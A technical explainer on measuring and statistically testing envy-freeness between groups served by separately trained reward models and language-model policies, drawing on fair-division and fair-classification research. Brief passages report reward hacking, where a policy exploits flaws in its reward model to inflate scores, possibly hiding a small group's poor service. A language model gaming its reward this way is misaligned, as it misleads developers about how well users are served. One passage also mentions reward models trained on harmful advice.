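# Envy-freeness between groups served by different personalized AI models

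## What it means for a group to envy another group's model

Developers train language models on human judgements about which of two responses is better, and people often disagree. Developers can address this by building a separate model for each group of users, such as a country, age band or political camp. A group-specific model, whether a full copy or a version of a shared model, serves only the members of one group. A generic model is trained on everyone's data and does not use group membership.

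A group envies another group's model if, by its members' own standards, that model would serve them better than the one the developer built for them. The models are envy-free if no group envies another's. The idea comes from the economics of fair division, and computer scientists took it up in the late 2010s, mostly for recommender systems and for classifiers, which sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants into approved and refused. No published study appears to have tested for envy between language models built for different groups. The definitions can be applied to language models fairly easily, but the results measured on recommender systems and classifiers may not hold for them.

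### How a group gets its own model

Developers usually fit a language model to people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides into three steps. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good examples of the task, such as dialogue or summarisation. Second, the developer has this model write pairs of responses to the same prompts, asks people which response in each pair they prefer, and uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores how good a response is. Third, the developer fine-tunes the language model again to make it more likely to write responses with high scores. Researchers call the language model a policy at this stage, meaning a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt a probability.

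A group gets its own model when the developer runs the second and third steps on comparisons from that group's members alone.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

The probability that a person chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in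 scores into a probability. Adding ten points to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 from group A's reward model can't be compared directly with a score of 7 from group B's. Comparing the two reward models requires another measure, such as how often each one ranks a pair of responses the way a person did.

In the last step the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

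average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the model from the first step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from those of π₀, and the positive number β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Replacing r with group g's reward model gives group g's policy. A developer may therefore have both a reward model and a policy for each group, and a group can envy either one of another group's.

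The argument for separate models is that pooling feedback can leave a smaller group badly served. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model fitted to a mixed population reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Suppose that a group supplying 80% of the comparisons picks the longer of two answers with probability 0.7, and that a group supplying the other 20% picks it with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which favours the long answer that the smaller group usually rejects. Chakraborty and colleagues saw this happen with data on film reviews, where the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about brevity. The language model they trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

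Researchers already build models for single groups. *PAFO* (2026) starts from a reward model trained on mixed data, which mostly picks up the majority's preferences, and trains it further on each minority group's comparisons, so that each group has its own reward model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares language models fine-tuned on feedback from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black raters. Models trained on women's feedback produced less toxic text than those trained on men's (a pooled effect of 0.035), and models trained on liberals' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' (0.049). *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tests 13 demographic groups with four base models and three alignment methods, and finds that the gain in matching a group's opinions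 varies by target group.

So it matters whose feedback a model is trained on. But to find out which model each group would rather use, each group has to judge the other groups' models as well as its own. A difference in toxicity between the women's model and the men's is not enough to tell which one women would prefer.

### From dividing goods to handing out models

The economist Duncan Foley proposed such a comparison in 1967, for divisions of goods. Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, quotes the instruction: "Ask each person to imagine changing places with every other". If nobody is willing to change, the division is equitable. Velez credits Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, with a simpler version, in which no person prefers another's share to their own. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, notes that Tinbergen had discussed the test earlier, in 1953, after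 working it out in conversation with the physicist Ehrenfest, though economists came to know it through Foley.

Each person ranks the shares by their own preferences, so the test doesn't require comparing Ann's pleasure in her share with Ben's pleasure in his. "Envy" is a technical term here and doesn't imply resentment. Thomson remarks that a more neutral phrase, such as "robustness under permutations", might be more accurate. According to an *Editors' Note* in a journal that published Varian's reply, the ideal of equality of resources that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended in 1981 relies heavily on the idea of envy-freeness.

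In Varian's version, people care only about their own share. Foley's wording, in which two people trade places and the rest of the division stays the same, also makes sense for people who care what others receive. Applying Varian's simpler version to models requires assuming that a group's satisfaction depends only on its own model. That is plausible for a writing assistant, but less plausible for a model that drafts political messages the other groups will read.

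A developer can run one model for any number of groups, so if group C envies group A's model, C can have it while A keeps it. With a cake, if Ann envies Ben's slice, she can have it only if Ben gives it up. Thomson distinguishes trading bundles with another person from receiving an identical copy of that person's bundle. With a fixed stock of goods, handing out a copy is impossible unless the two bundles were already the same. Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) observe in *Envy-Free Classification* that classifier outcomes, like models, are non-excludable, so one envy-free solution gives all individuals their favourite outcome. Conflict returns when the decision maker's own objective, such as advertising revenue, is at odds with what people want.

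Envy over a divided cake can result from scarcity, but when one group envies another's model, the developer usually already has a better model for the envious group and has assigned it to others.

A developer can also eliminate envy by giving every group the same model. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah observe in *Harm Ratio* that the notion of envy becomes vacuous when one outcome applies to everyone. A single generic model is therefore envy-free however badly it serves some of its users, because no other group has a different model for them to prefer.

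### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, applied the envy test to groups of people and the classifiers used to make decisions about them. Most earlier work on fair machine learning required parity, meaning equal treatment or equal results for each group. Parity in treatment rules out any use of group membership in the decision. Parity in impact requires that the same fraction of each group get the favourable decision, such as a loan. Zafar and colleagues replaced both requirements with conditions based on what each group would prefer.

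They measure the benefit of a classifier to a group by the fraction of the group that gets the favourable decision. Write B(g, h) for the benefit that group g would get from group h's classifier. A set of classifiers gives preferred treatment if

B(g, g) ≥ B(g, h) for all groups g and h,

so that no group could collect more favourable decisions by presenting itself as another group. The set gives preferred impact if

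B(g, g) ≥ B(g, parity) for every group g,

where the right-hand side is the benefit that group g would get from a given classifier that satisfies parity in impact. Preferred treatment is envy-freeness between groups. Preferred impact comes from the theory of bargaining, where two parties seek a deal that both like at least as well as a fallback, and here the parity classifier is the fallback. Each condition is looser than the kind of parity it replaces. A system that applies one classifier to everyone gives preferred treatment automatically.

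Their example has two groups, men and women, and two features of each person. One feature predicts the correct decision well for women, and the other does so for men. The most accurate single rule for everyone rejects all the men. Adding parity in impact evens out the two groups' results, but it lowers accuracy by rejecting women who should have had a favourable decision. If each group instead has its own classifier, built on the feature that works for that group, men would get fewer favourable decisions from the women's classifier than from their own, and women fewer from the men's, so neither group envies the other. Both groups also do better than under parity in impact, and the decisions are more accurate overall than under either parity rule.

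Envy-freeness and preferred impact do not imply each other. Zafar and colleagues trained classifiers for preferred impact on 20,000 artificial data points and reached an accuracy of 76%, against 57% for the parity classifier. Both groups were better off than under parity, but one still envied the other because it got favourable decisions 86% of the time from its own classifier and would have got them 96% of the time from the other group's.

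Preferred treatment allows large inequalities between groups. When Zafar and colleagues trained classifiers on the same data with preferred treatment as a constraint, one group received favourable decisions 20% of the time and the other 84%. The condition held because swapping classifiers would have lowered these rates to 17% and 83%, respectively. The absence of envy does not resolve an objection to the 64-point gap itself. Zafar and colleagues accept that parity is the more desirable goal in some settings.

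Counting favourable decisions has no obvious equivalent for a language model, so a later version of the idea fits better. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) let each group prefer the classifier that makes fewer errors on its members. They had medicine in mind, where a patient wants a correct diagnosis rather than a positive one. They studied decoupling, which means training a separate model for each group on that group's data. They required each group's classifier to make no more errors on that group than another group's classifier would, and no more than a pooled classifier that ignores group membership. They called the second requirement rationality. It resembles preferred impact, except that the fallback is an ordinary generic model with no parity constraint.

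Ustun and colleagues give a small example in which parity leaves both groups worse off than separate classifiers would. Whatever suggests a positive label in group A suggests a negative one in group B. Separate classifiers get 33% of cases wrong in each group. Without constraints, a pooled classifier follows group A, which has slightly more data, and so applies the worst possible rule to group B. If it is forced to be equally accurate for both groups, it gets 50% wrong in each.

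### The envy gap

To apply these conditions to models of any kind, one needs a number for how well a model serves a group. Let V(g, h) be how well group h's model serves group g, with higher numbers better, and let V(g, 0) be how well the generic model serves group g. The envy gap of group g towards group h is

E(g, h) = V(g, h) − V(g, g).

It is the amount that group g would gain by moving to group h's model. A positive gap is envy. The models are envy-free if

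E(g, h) ≤ 0 for all groups g and h,

and they satisfy rationality if

V(g, g) ≥ V(g, 0) for every group g.

Parity in results would instead require V(g, g) = V(h, h) for every pair of groups g and h. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) imposes this kind of condition on reward models for language models, which must match human preferences about equally well in every demographic group.

Papers use different sign conventions for envy. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) measures the gain a group gets from its own model, so a negative value there is a positive envy gap here. Ustun and colleagues print a "preference gap" whose sign is inconsistent with their own conditions, so their inequalities between error rates are the safer guide. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) defines envy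 between groups with the same sign as the envy gap, but counts a gap as envy only if it exceeds a small tolerance ε.

In an invented example, a developer has trained a reward model for each of three groups, A, B and C, and a generic model on all the groups' comparisons together. The cross-group table has a row for each group and a column for each model. Each entry is the model's accuracy for that group, which is the percentage of the group's comparisons kept out of training in which the model gives the higher score to the response the person chose. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

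| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 82 | 70 | 68 | 76 |
| Group B | 66 | 79 | 71 | 73 |
| Group C | 74 | 69 | 70 | 72 |

In group C's row, its own model scores 70 and group A's model scores 74, so E(C, A) = 74 − 70 = 4, and group C envies group A. It does not envy group B, since E(C, B) = 69 − 70 = −1. Group C's model also fails rationality, because the generic model scores 72. If the developer gave group C a copy of model A, group C's accuracy would rise by 4 points and group A's would stay at 82. This example treats the figures as exact. With real data, a gap of 4 points could be noise, so checking for envy requires a statistical test.

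Group B's own model scores 79 for group B, which is 3 points less than model A scores for group A. A parity rule would count this disparity as a violation, but group B envies nobody, because model A would score only 66 for it and model C only 71. The disparity may have a harmless cause, such as more disagreement within group B than within group A, which would make group B's choices harder for any model to predict. Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues describe a similar case between two individuals, in which Bob's credit card has worse terms than Alice's but he still prefers it because its rewards programme suits him.

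An average across groups hides group C's problem. If the three groups are equally large, the group-specific models average 77% on their own groups and the generic model averages 73.7%, which looks like a success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for serving people with different values, warns that pooled averages can hide failures like this. Suriyakumar and colleagues found a real case in a classifier that screens for sleep apnoea. Giving it patients' sex and age group lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4% but raised the error for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9%, and the harm also appeared on test data.

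Envy and irrationality often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the generic model had scored 69 for group C, rationality would hold but group C would still envy group A. If model A had scored 69 for group C and the generic model 72, there would be no envy but rationality would fail. A developer who served everyone with the generic model would pass both checks, but the scores for groups A and B would each fall by 6 points. The two conditions are minimum requirements for personalization and do not measure how much good it does.

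These conditions also concern averages. Papers often describe them in terms of majorities. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), which still uses both conditions, says that most members of a group would stick to their assigned model if they could choose. This is nearly right for a classifier that makes one decision per person. If model A makes fewer errors on a group than model C, more than half of the members for whom exactly one model is correct are better off with model A. With a language model, each person supplies many comparisons, and a few people with strong and consistent tastes can move the group's average on their own. Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues object to all group-level criteria, arguing that a result can satisfy them and still be patently unfair to individuals.

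Suriyakumar and colleagues connect the two conditions to what people would do if they could report their own group. Someone who withholds the information gets the generic model, and someone who misreports it gets another group's model. When rationality and envy-freeness both hold, telling the truth gives each person the best expected performance available. In the invented example, members of group C would do better on average by withholding their group, and better still by claiming to belong to group A.

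## Choosing the groups and the measure of what they prefer

Before filling in a cross-group table, a developer has to decide which groups get a row and what the numbers measure. Either decision can change whether the models count as envy-free. For example, the same models can look envy-free in a comparison of women with men but fail once the developer looks at older women separately.

### Single attributes, intersections and clusters

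The simplest way to divide users is by one attribute, such as gender, politics or ethnicity, as Ali, Zhao and colleagues did in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. These groups are large enough to supply plenty of data, but their members may disagree with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A model trained for conservatives therefore learns from people who often disagree about what is toxic.

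Which attribute matters also depends on what people are judging. In the same data, women and men differed in how toxic they found the responses, but not significantly in how helpful. Raters aged 51 to 60 found the responses less helpful than the youngest raters did, while age made no consistent difference to ratings of toxicity.

Combining attributes gives narrower groups, such as liberal women over 50. Each yes-or-no attribute splits every existing group in two, so k attributes give 2^k groups, and ten give 1,024. Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people, so ten attributes would leave about one person per group on average, and each person rated only five responses.

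A developer doesn't need a separate model for every group it checks. With one model for women and one for men, the developer could still check all 1,024 subgroups, using a table with 1,024 rows and two columns. Each subgroup's own model is then the one its members currently get.

Clustering groups people by the choices they make instead of by such labels. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) studied 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model that represented each person's tastes as a list of 16 numbers, split the people into two clusters with similar lists, and trained a reward model for each cluster. On pairs of summaries kept out of training, the generic reward model picked the one the person preferred 52.1% of the time, and the clusters' own models did so 53.2% and 52.7%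 of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of the three models had learned much about these people. The paper doesn't report how well either cluster's model did on the other cluster's pairs, which a test for envy would need.

Members of a cluster have similar preferences, which is the similarity that matters here. But neither they nor a regulator would recognise the cluster by name, and the developer can't place a new user in one until that user has made some choices. Clusters can also cut across groups people care about, such as women or older people, so finding no envy between clusters is weak evidence about those groups. And if the developer uses the same choices to form the clusters and to test for envy, the test is too easy to pass, because those choices determined which model each person got.

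### How broad groups hide envy

In another invented example, a developer has one reward model for women and one for men, and measures both models' accuracy for four subgroups of equal size.

| | Own model | Other model | Envy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Older women | 68 | 74 | +6 |
| Younger men | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Older men | 82 | 72 | −10 |

For women, the women's model scores 74 on average and the men's model scores 72. For men, the men's model averages 76 and the women's model 74, so neither sex envies the other. Dividing people by age shows no envy either. Younger people average 75 with the models they have and would average 73 if they swapped, and the same is true of older people. But older women and younger men, who make up half of all users, would each gain 6 points from the other model.

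This can happen because a group's envy gap is the average of its subgroups' gaps, weighted by their size:

E(g, h) = Σ wₛ · E(s, h),

where wₛ is the share of group g that belongs to subgroup s. For women this is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 6 = −2. If no subgroup has a positive gap then the whole group can't have one, but a negative gap for the group doesn't rule out positive gaps inside it. The formula applies to any measure that averages over members.

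Whether a test finds envy depends on how someone divides the users into groups. Researchers call this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the title of a 2018 paper by Kearns and colleagues. A developer who picked the groups after seeing the scores could choose ones that show no envy, so it is safer to fix the groups in advance.

Checking many groups takes more data, though their number matters less than one might expect. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, let the developer choose any groups, including overlapping ones, and ask how far the envy in a training set can differ from the envy in the population. For classifiers from a simple enough family, they prove that the error stays below ε for every pair of groups, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of sampled pairs of people is at least

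512 · ln(8P/δ) / ε²,

where P is the number of pairs of groups. The logarithm grows slowly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 295,000 samples for two pairs of groups and about 970,000 for the million or so ordered pairs among 1,024 groups.

Small groups still need a lot of data, because this result bounds only one group's envy of another multiplied by the share of the sample that belongs to that pair. With 1,024 equal groups, that share is about one in a million, so the developer learns nothing about any particular pair if the error can be as large as 0.1.

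### What each measure misses

Zafar and colleagues used the share of a group that gets the favourable decision as their measure, which is sensible only if everyone wants the same decision. The nearest equivalent for a language model might be the share of requests it answers instead of refusing. But parents might prefer a model that refuses some of their children's requests, and this measure would count every refusal against the model.

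Prediction error, which Ustun and colleagues used, counts all mistakes equally. Hossain and colleagues discuss a 2018 proposal by Ramnarayan to weight a wrong loan decision by its financial impact, which depends on the applicant's wealth. Measuring error also requires a correct answer to compare with, so a developer could use it for medical questions but not for the tone of a condolence letter.

For reward models, the natural measure is accuracy on held-out comparisons made by the group's own members. The result depends heavily on which comparisons are used. If one answer in each pair is better written, every group's model will score it higher, and the envy gaps will be close to zero however much the groups' tastes differ.

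Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a set of answer pairs to avoid this. They took 2,830 questions, each with criteria specific to the user who asked it, and had a language model write one answer to meet the criteria and one to avoid them. Human raters scored both on a scale from 1 to 5. Across three topics, answers written to meet the user's criteria averaged at least 4.84 for meeting them, and answers written to avoid them averaged at most 1.49. Average scores for helpfulness were much closer, at 4.89 to 4.97 for the first kind and 4.30 to 4.55 for the second.

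The best model that Ma and colleagues tested picked the right answer in 75.9% of pairs on its best topic. It had no information about the user, so it must have relied on wishes that many users share or on the remaining difference in quality. The reward models they fine-tuned on this kind of data, mostly with methods designed for personalization, scored only 49% to 68%. The data contained one question per user, so those methods had little information about each person. Still, a personalized reward model can evidently be worse than a strong generic one at predicting personal preferences.

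Accuracy also averages over topics. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an extreme case. Reward models fine-tuned on harmful advice scored the harmful answer higher in 86.0% to 97.3% of held-out pairs, but their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points. A group's model could likewise fail on the topic its members care most about and lose only a few points of accuracy across all their comparisons.

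Users talk to a policy rather than a reward model, and a preference can be stronger in one than in the other. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a reward model trained on the harmful pairs favoured the harmful answer in at least 87.6% of held-out pairs, while a language model trained directly on the same pairs did so in at most 71.2%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) draws on studies of reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, to make the broader point that an accurate reward model does not guarantee a well-aligned policy. Finding no envy when comparing two groups' reward models is therefore limited evidence that neither group would envy the other's policy.

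Two measures, expected reward and choice rate, apply directly to policies. For expected reward, the developer has each policy answer prompts from group g, scores the answers with g's reward model, and averages each policy's scores. For choice rate, the developer shows members of g two policies' answers to the same prompt and counts how often they choose each. Group g envies another group's policy if its members choose that policy's answers over their own policy's more than half the time.

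Expected reward and win rate can give different results even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose that a group's own policy gives the better answer to 75 of every 100 prompts, by one point of reward, and another group's policy gives the better answer to the other 25, by four points. The other policy's expected reward is higher by 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, so the group envies it by that measure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, members choose the better answer 73% of the time when it is better by one point and 98% of the time when it is better by four. They would therefore choose their own policy's answers about 55% of the time, so there is no envy when it is measured by win rate.

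Expected reward takes account of the size of each lead, but in a Bradley–Terry model that size reflects how consistently people choose an answer, not how much the choice matters to them. For example, nearly everyone might prefer the answer without a spelling mistake but hardly care about the difference. Neither measure captures importance unless the developer asks about it separately.

### Scoring a policy with the reward model that trained it

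Expected reward has a further problem if the reward model that scores the policies also trained the group's own policy. Write R(π) for the average score that g's reward model gives to policy π. Training picks the policy π_g that maximises R(π) − β · KL(π, π₀), so if it succeeds, another group's policy π_h cannot do better on that objective:

R(π_h) − β · KL(π_h, π₀) ≤ R(π_g) − β · KL(π_g, π₀).

Rearranging gives a limit on the measured envy gap:

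R(π_h) − R(π_g) ≤ β · [KL(π_h, π₀) − KL(π_g, π₀)].

If π_h has moved no further from the starting model than π_g has, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the test cannot find envy on the prompts used in training. This is true whether or not the reward model reflects what the group's members want, and even if someone had scrambled the group's comparisons beforehand. A finding of no envy then shows little more than that the training worked.

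A group can still envy a policy that has moved further from the starting model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that applies here. A starting model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the neutral answer at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With β = 1, training on these values raises the share of neutral answers to 23%, which is worth 1.23 to the user on average. Training on values of 3 and 0 raises it to 69%, which is worth 1.69 to the same user. If the second set of values belonged to a group that felt more strongly about neutrality, the user's group would envy that group's policy.

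Wang and colleagues also show how far a reward model's scores can diverge from an outside judgement. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model to help choose each next token. As they gave the reward model more influence, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided model's fell below 40%. A user should therefore prefer the guided model if preference is measured by expected reward, but the unguided one if it is measured by GPT-4's ratings. The two measures could disagree in the same way when comparing two groups' policies.

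*One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that reward hacking can be worse for personalized reward models, because they learn from limited and possibly narrow feedback. Small groups are probably most at risk. A policy that exploits the flaws in a small group's reward model will also get inflated scores from that model, which could hide the group's envy if the developer serves it badly.

A reward model not used in training gives a more independent score. Wang and colleagues guided a language model with one reward model and scored its answers with another. They compared ordinary guidance with their own method, which rescales the reward so that answers above a threshold score close to a fixed maximum. Their method did better in all three combinations they tested, with average scores of 3.40 against 3.20, −0.66 against −0.97, and −4.52 against −4.58.

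They suggest that the third gain is smaller than the second because its reward models disagree more, ranking 40.3% of answer pairs differently, compared with 31.0% for the second. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The second and third scores come from different reward models, so the gains of 0.31 and 0.06 are on different scales and can't be compared.

The reward models in this experiment came from different preference datasets, not different groups of users, but some of the scores resemble a row of a cross-group table. With the rescaled reward, a reward model called Skywork-Qwen gave an average score of 3.33 to answers it had guided and 3.40 to answers guided by another, Skywork-Llama, which looks like envy. With ordinary guidance, the scores were 3.23 and 3.20, which looks like no envy. Neither comparison is a fair test, because the two reward models guided different language models.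 To measure envy between policies guided by different reward models, the developer would have to keep the language model and the prompts the same.

Group members who supplied none of the training data are the most direct independent judges, but they are expensive and may miss factual errors in a long answer. A second reward model, trained on these members' comparisons, is cheaper to use repeatedly. It won't share the first model's random errors, but it will share any caused by how the developer collected the comparisons.

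Language models can also act as judges, as long as they judge by the group's preferences. Wang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 listed general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Ali and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score toxicity and emotional awareness, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but experts may not share a group's preferences. If a judge applied one standard to every group and used the same prompts, every row of the cross-group table would contain the same scores. Every group without the top-scoring model would then appear to envy the group that had it. A useful judge needs information about what the group prefers, and the developer needs to check its judgments against members' own choices.

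### Averages, majorities and individuals

All these measures reduce a group's preferences to one number. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe what this loses. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, always giving the first leaves the 49% unhappy, while giving each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

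The same division can exist inside a group. If group A's model gives the first answer and group B's model gives the second, group A as a whole does not envy group B, although 49% of group A's members would prefer B's answer.

A group's average prediction error similarly hides differences between its members. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, and its own classifier and another group's classifier make different yes-or-no predictions for 100 of them. If the group's own classifier is right about 55 of those people and the other is right about 45, the group has no envy on average, but 45 of its members would be better served by the other classifier. The choice of classifier makes no difference to the remaining 900.

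Majority preferences within a group can form a cycle, which cannot happen with average scores. Suppose a third of a group ranks three models in the order A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever model the group has, two-thirds of its members would prefer the same other model, so some envy is unavoidable.

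Averaging over a group requires a common scale for different people's preferences. Foley's original test did not need one, and Hossain and colleagues point out that economists who study fair division usually avoid averaging for this reason. Counting every comparison equally is one way to set the scale, but then a person who supplies 500 comparisons counts ten times as much as a person who supplies 50.

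Asking many people a few questions each reduces this imbalance and gives better estimates. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between a reward model's error on the collected data and its error across the population. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a separately drawn rater. It never falls to zero if the number of raters is fixed, however many comparisons each rater makes.

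A stricter approach is to ask whether any individual envies another. Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues call a classifier envy-free if

u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)) for all individuals x and x′,

where h(x) is the outcome that x receives, which may be a lottery, and u is how much x values an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. They also define an approximate version. A classifier is (α, β)-envy-free if, for two people drawn at random, the probability that the first envies the second by more than β is at most α.

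Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues asked whether a classifier that is envy-free for a sample of people will be nearly envy-free for everyone else. Without restrictions on the classifier, it may not be. They imagine a population of 4^q types of people, where q is the number of features that describe each person, and a coin toss decides which of two outcomes each type prefers. With ten features, half of the types is more than 500,000, and knowing what they all prefer reveals nothing about the rest. Any rule for extending the classifier to the remaining types will therefore give many people the wrong outcome.

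A much smaller sample is enough if the classifier chooses at random among m fixed rules from a simple family. The Natarajan dimension d measures how complex the family is. It is the largest number of people who can each be assigned two alternative outcomes so that the family can produce every combination of them. If the number of sampled pairs of people is proportional to d · m²/γ², ignoring logarithms, then with high probability a classifier that is (α, β)-envy-free on the sample is (α + 7γ, β + 4γ)-envy-free in the population. With γ = 0.01, for example, if there is no envy in the sample, then envy of more than 0.04 very probably affects at most 7% of pairs in the population.

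Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues had advertisements in mind as the outcomes, but the outcomes could also be language models. The classifier would then be the rule that assigns a model to each user. The theorem would still apply if the developer could find out how well every model serves each person in the sample. The class of rules that can assign any model to each of the 2^k groups formed by k binary attributes has a Natarajan dimension of 2^k, so each extra attribute would roughly double the sample required.

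Individual envy-freeness is very demanding, however. If each user gets one model, every user must get the available model that is best for them. When everyone wants the same outcome, such as a loan, everyone must have the same chance of getting it, which Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues consider unreasonable.

Hossain and colleagues relax the condition by averaging over groups. Group G does not envy group H if the average of

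u(x, h(x′)) − u(x, h(x))

is zero or less, where x is a member of G and x′ is a member of H. They tested this in simulated advertising with five advertisements and, in most runs, four groups. Adding a penalty for group envy to the training cut the total envy between groups by about half or more, compared with minimising the advertiser's loss alone. A penalty for individual envy reduced envy slightly further, but took much longer to compute.

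This condition compares the outcomes that people receive, whereas Zafar, Ustun and their colleagues compare classifiers. Hossain and colleagues argue that comparing classifiers leaves a loophole. Suppose everyone wants a loan, and group G's classifier rejects all of G while group H's classifier accepts all of H. If H's classifier can identify members of G from their other features and would reject them too, G would gain nothing by switching, so it does not envy H. Comparing outcomes reveals the difference between the groups. When everyone wants the same decision, requiring that neither group envy the other under Hossain and colleagues' definition amounts to parity.

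The same loophole could exist for language models, because spelling, dialect and topic can all reveal something about a user. If group H's model gave worse answers to people who wrote like members of G, G would not envy H's model, even though H's members got better answers from it. Comparing outcomes is harder for language models than for loans, since the two groups ask different questions and an answer to someone else's question may be of little use. A developer could instead rewrite the questions G's members ask in the way H's members write, give them to H's model, and have G's members judge the answers.

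## Testing for envy on held-out data

In the first invented example, group C's own reward model was right on 70% of the group's comparisons, and group A's model was right on 74% of them. Whether group C really envies group A depends on how many comparisons those percentages come from. Ustun and colleagues and Suriyakumar and colleagues test for envy with nearly the same procedure. Both teams designed it for classifiers, but it also works for reward models, because a reward model is likewise either right or wrong about each comparison.

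### Filling in the cross-group table

The developer sets aside part of each group's data before training any models, because the training data would favour each group's own model. If a group's classifier makes the fewest possible errors on the group's training data, no other classifier of the same kind can do better there, so no group would appear to envy another on that data. Suriyakumar and colleagues kept back 20% of each dataset. Ustun and colleagues kept back 25%, then used a third of the remainder to choose between sets of classifiers. They needed both portions because a developer who picks the models with the least envy on some data can't use the same data as evidence that there is little envy.

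The developer then runs every model, including the generic one, on every group's held-out data and enters the results in the cross-group table. Testing reward models takes little work, since each model only has to score pairs of responses that people have already judged. Testing policies takes more work, because the developer has to generate new responses and have someone judge them.

The next step is to test each gap. With m groups, there are m tests of rationality, which compare each group's own model with the generic model, and m(m − 1) tests of envy, which compare each group's own model with every other group's model. The total is m², or 9 tests for three groups and 100 for ten. Fewer tests are needed if some groups share a model. Ustun and colleagues divided the people in a census dataset into 12 groups but trained only nine classifiers, which meant 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 tests. They present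 the results as a grid with a row for each group and a column for each classifier. Each cell shows how much a group's accuracy would change if it switched to that classifier, and is red if the evidence of envy is statistically significant.

### Testing a single gap

Suppose the developer has 500 held-out comparisons from group C. Both models are right about 310 of them and both are wrong about 90. Group A's model alone is right about 60, and group C's model alone is right about 40. Group A's model is therefore right about 74% of the comparisons and group C's model about 70%, as shown in the table.

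The McNemar test ignores the 400 comparisons on which the models are both right or both wrong, since these don't help to tell which model is better. If the models were equally accurate for group C, each of the other 100 comparisons would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least 60 heads in 100 tosses:

p = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed from k = 60 to 100, ≈ 0.028.

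Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to get k heads. The test is one-sided because only results that favour group A's model count as evidence of envy. It is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation.

Using the same comparisons for both models makes the test more sensitive. If the 74% and the 70% had come from two separate samples of 500, the p-value would have been about 0.08.

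The McNemar test applies only to right-or-wrong outcomes. For other measures, such as expected reward, Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend a bootstrap test. The developer draws 500 comparisons at random from group C's 500, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. The developer calculates the envy gap in this new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates how much the gap would vary between samples of 500. Here the standard deviation is about 2 points. To get a p-value, the developer subtracts the original gap of 4 points from all the new gaps, so that they centre on zero, and finds the share that are still at least 4. In this example that would be between 2% and 3%, in line with the McNemar test.

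### Correcting for the number of tests

The p-value of 0.028 is one of nine, so it is weaker evidence of envy than it would be from a single test. If every true gap were zero and the developer ran nine independent tests at the 10% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 61%. The largest gap in a table also tends to be an overestimate. If six true gaps were zero and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest estimate would average about 2.5 points.

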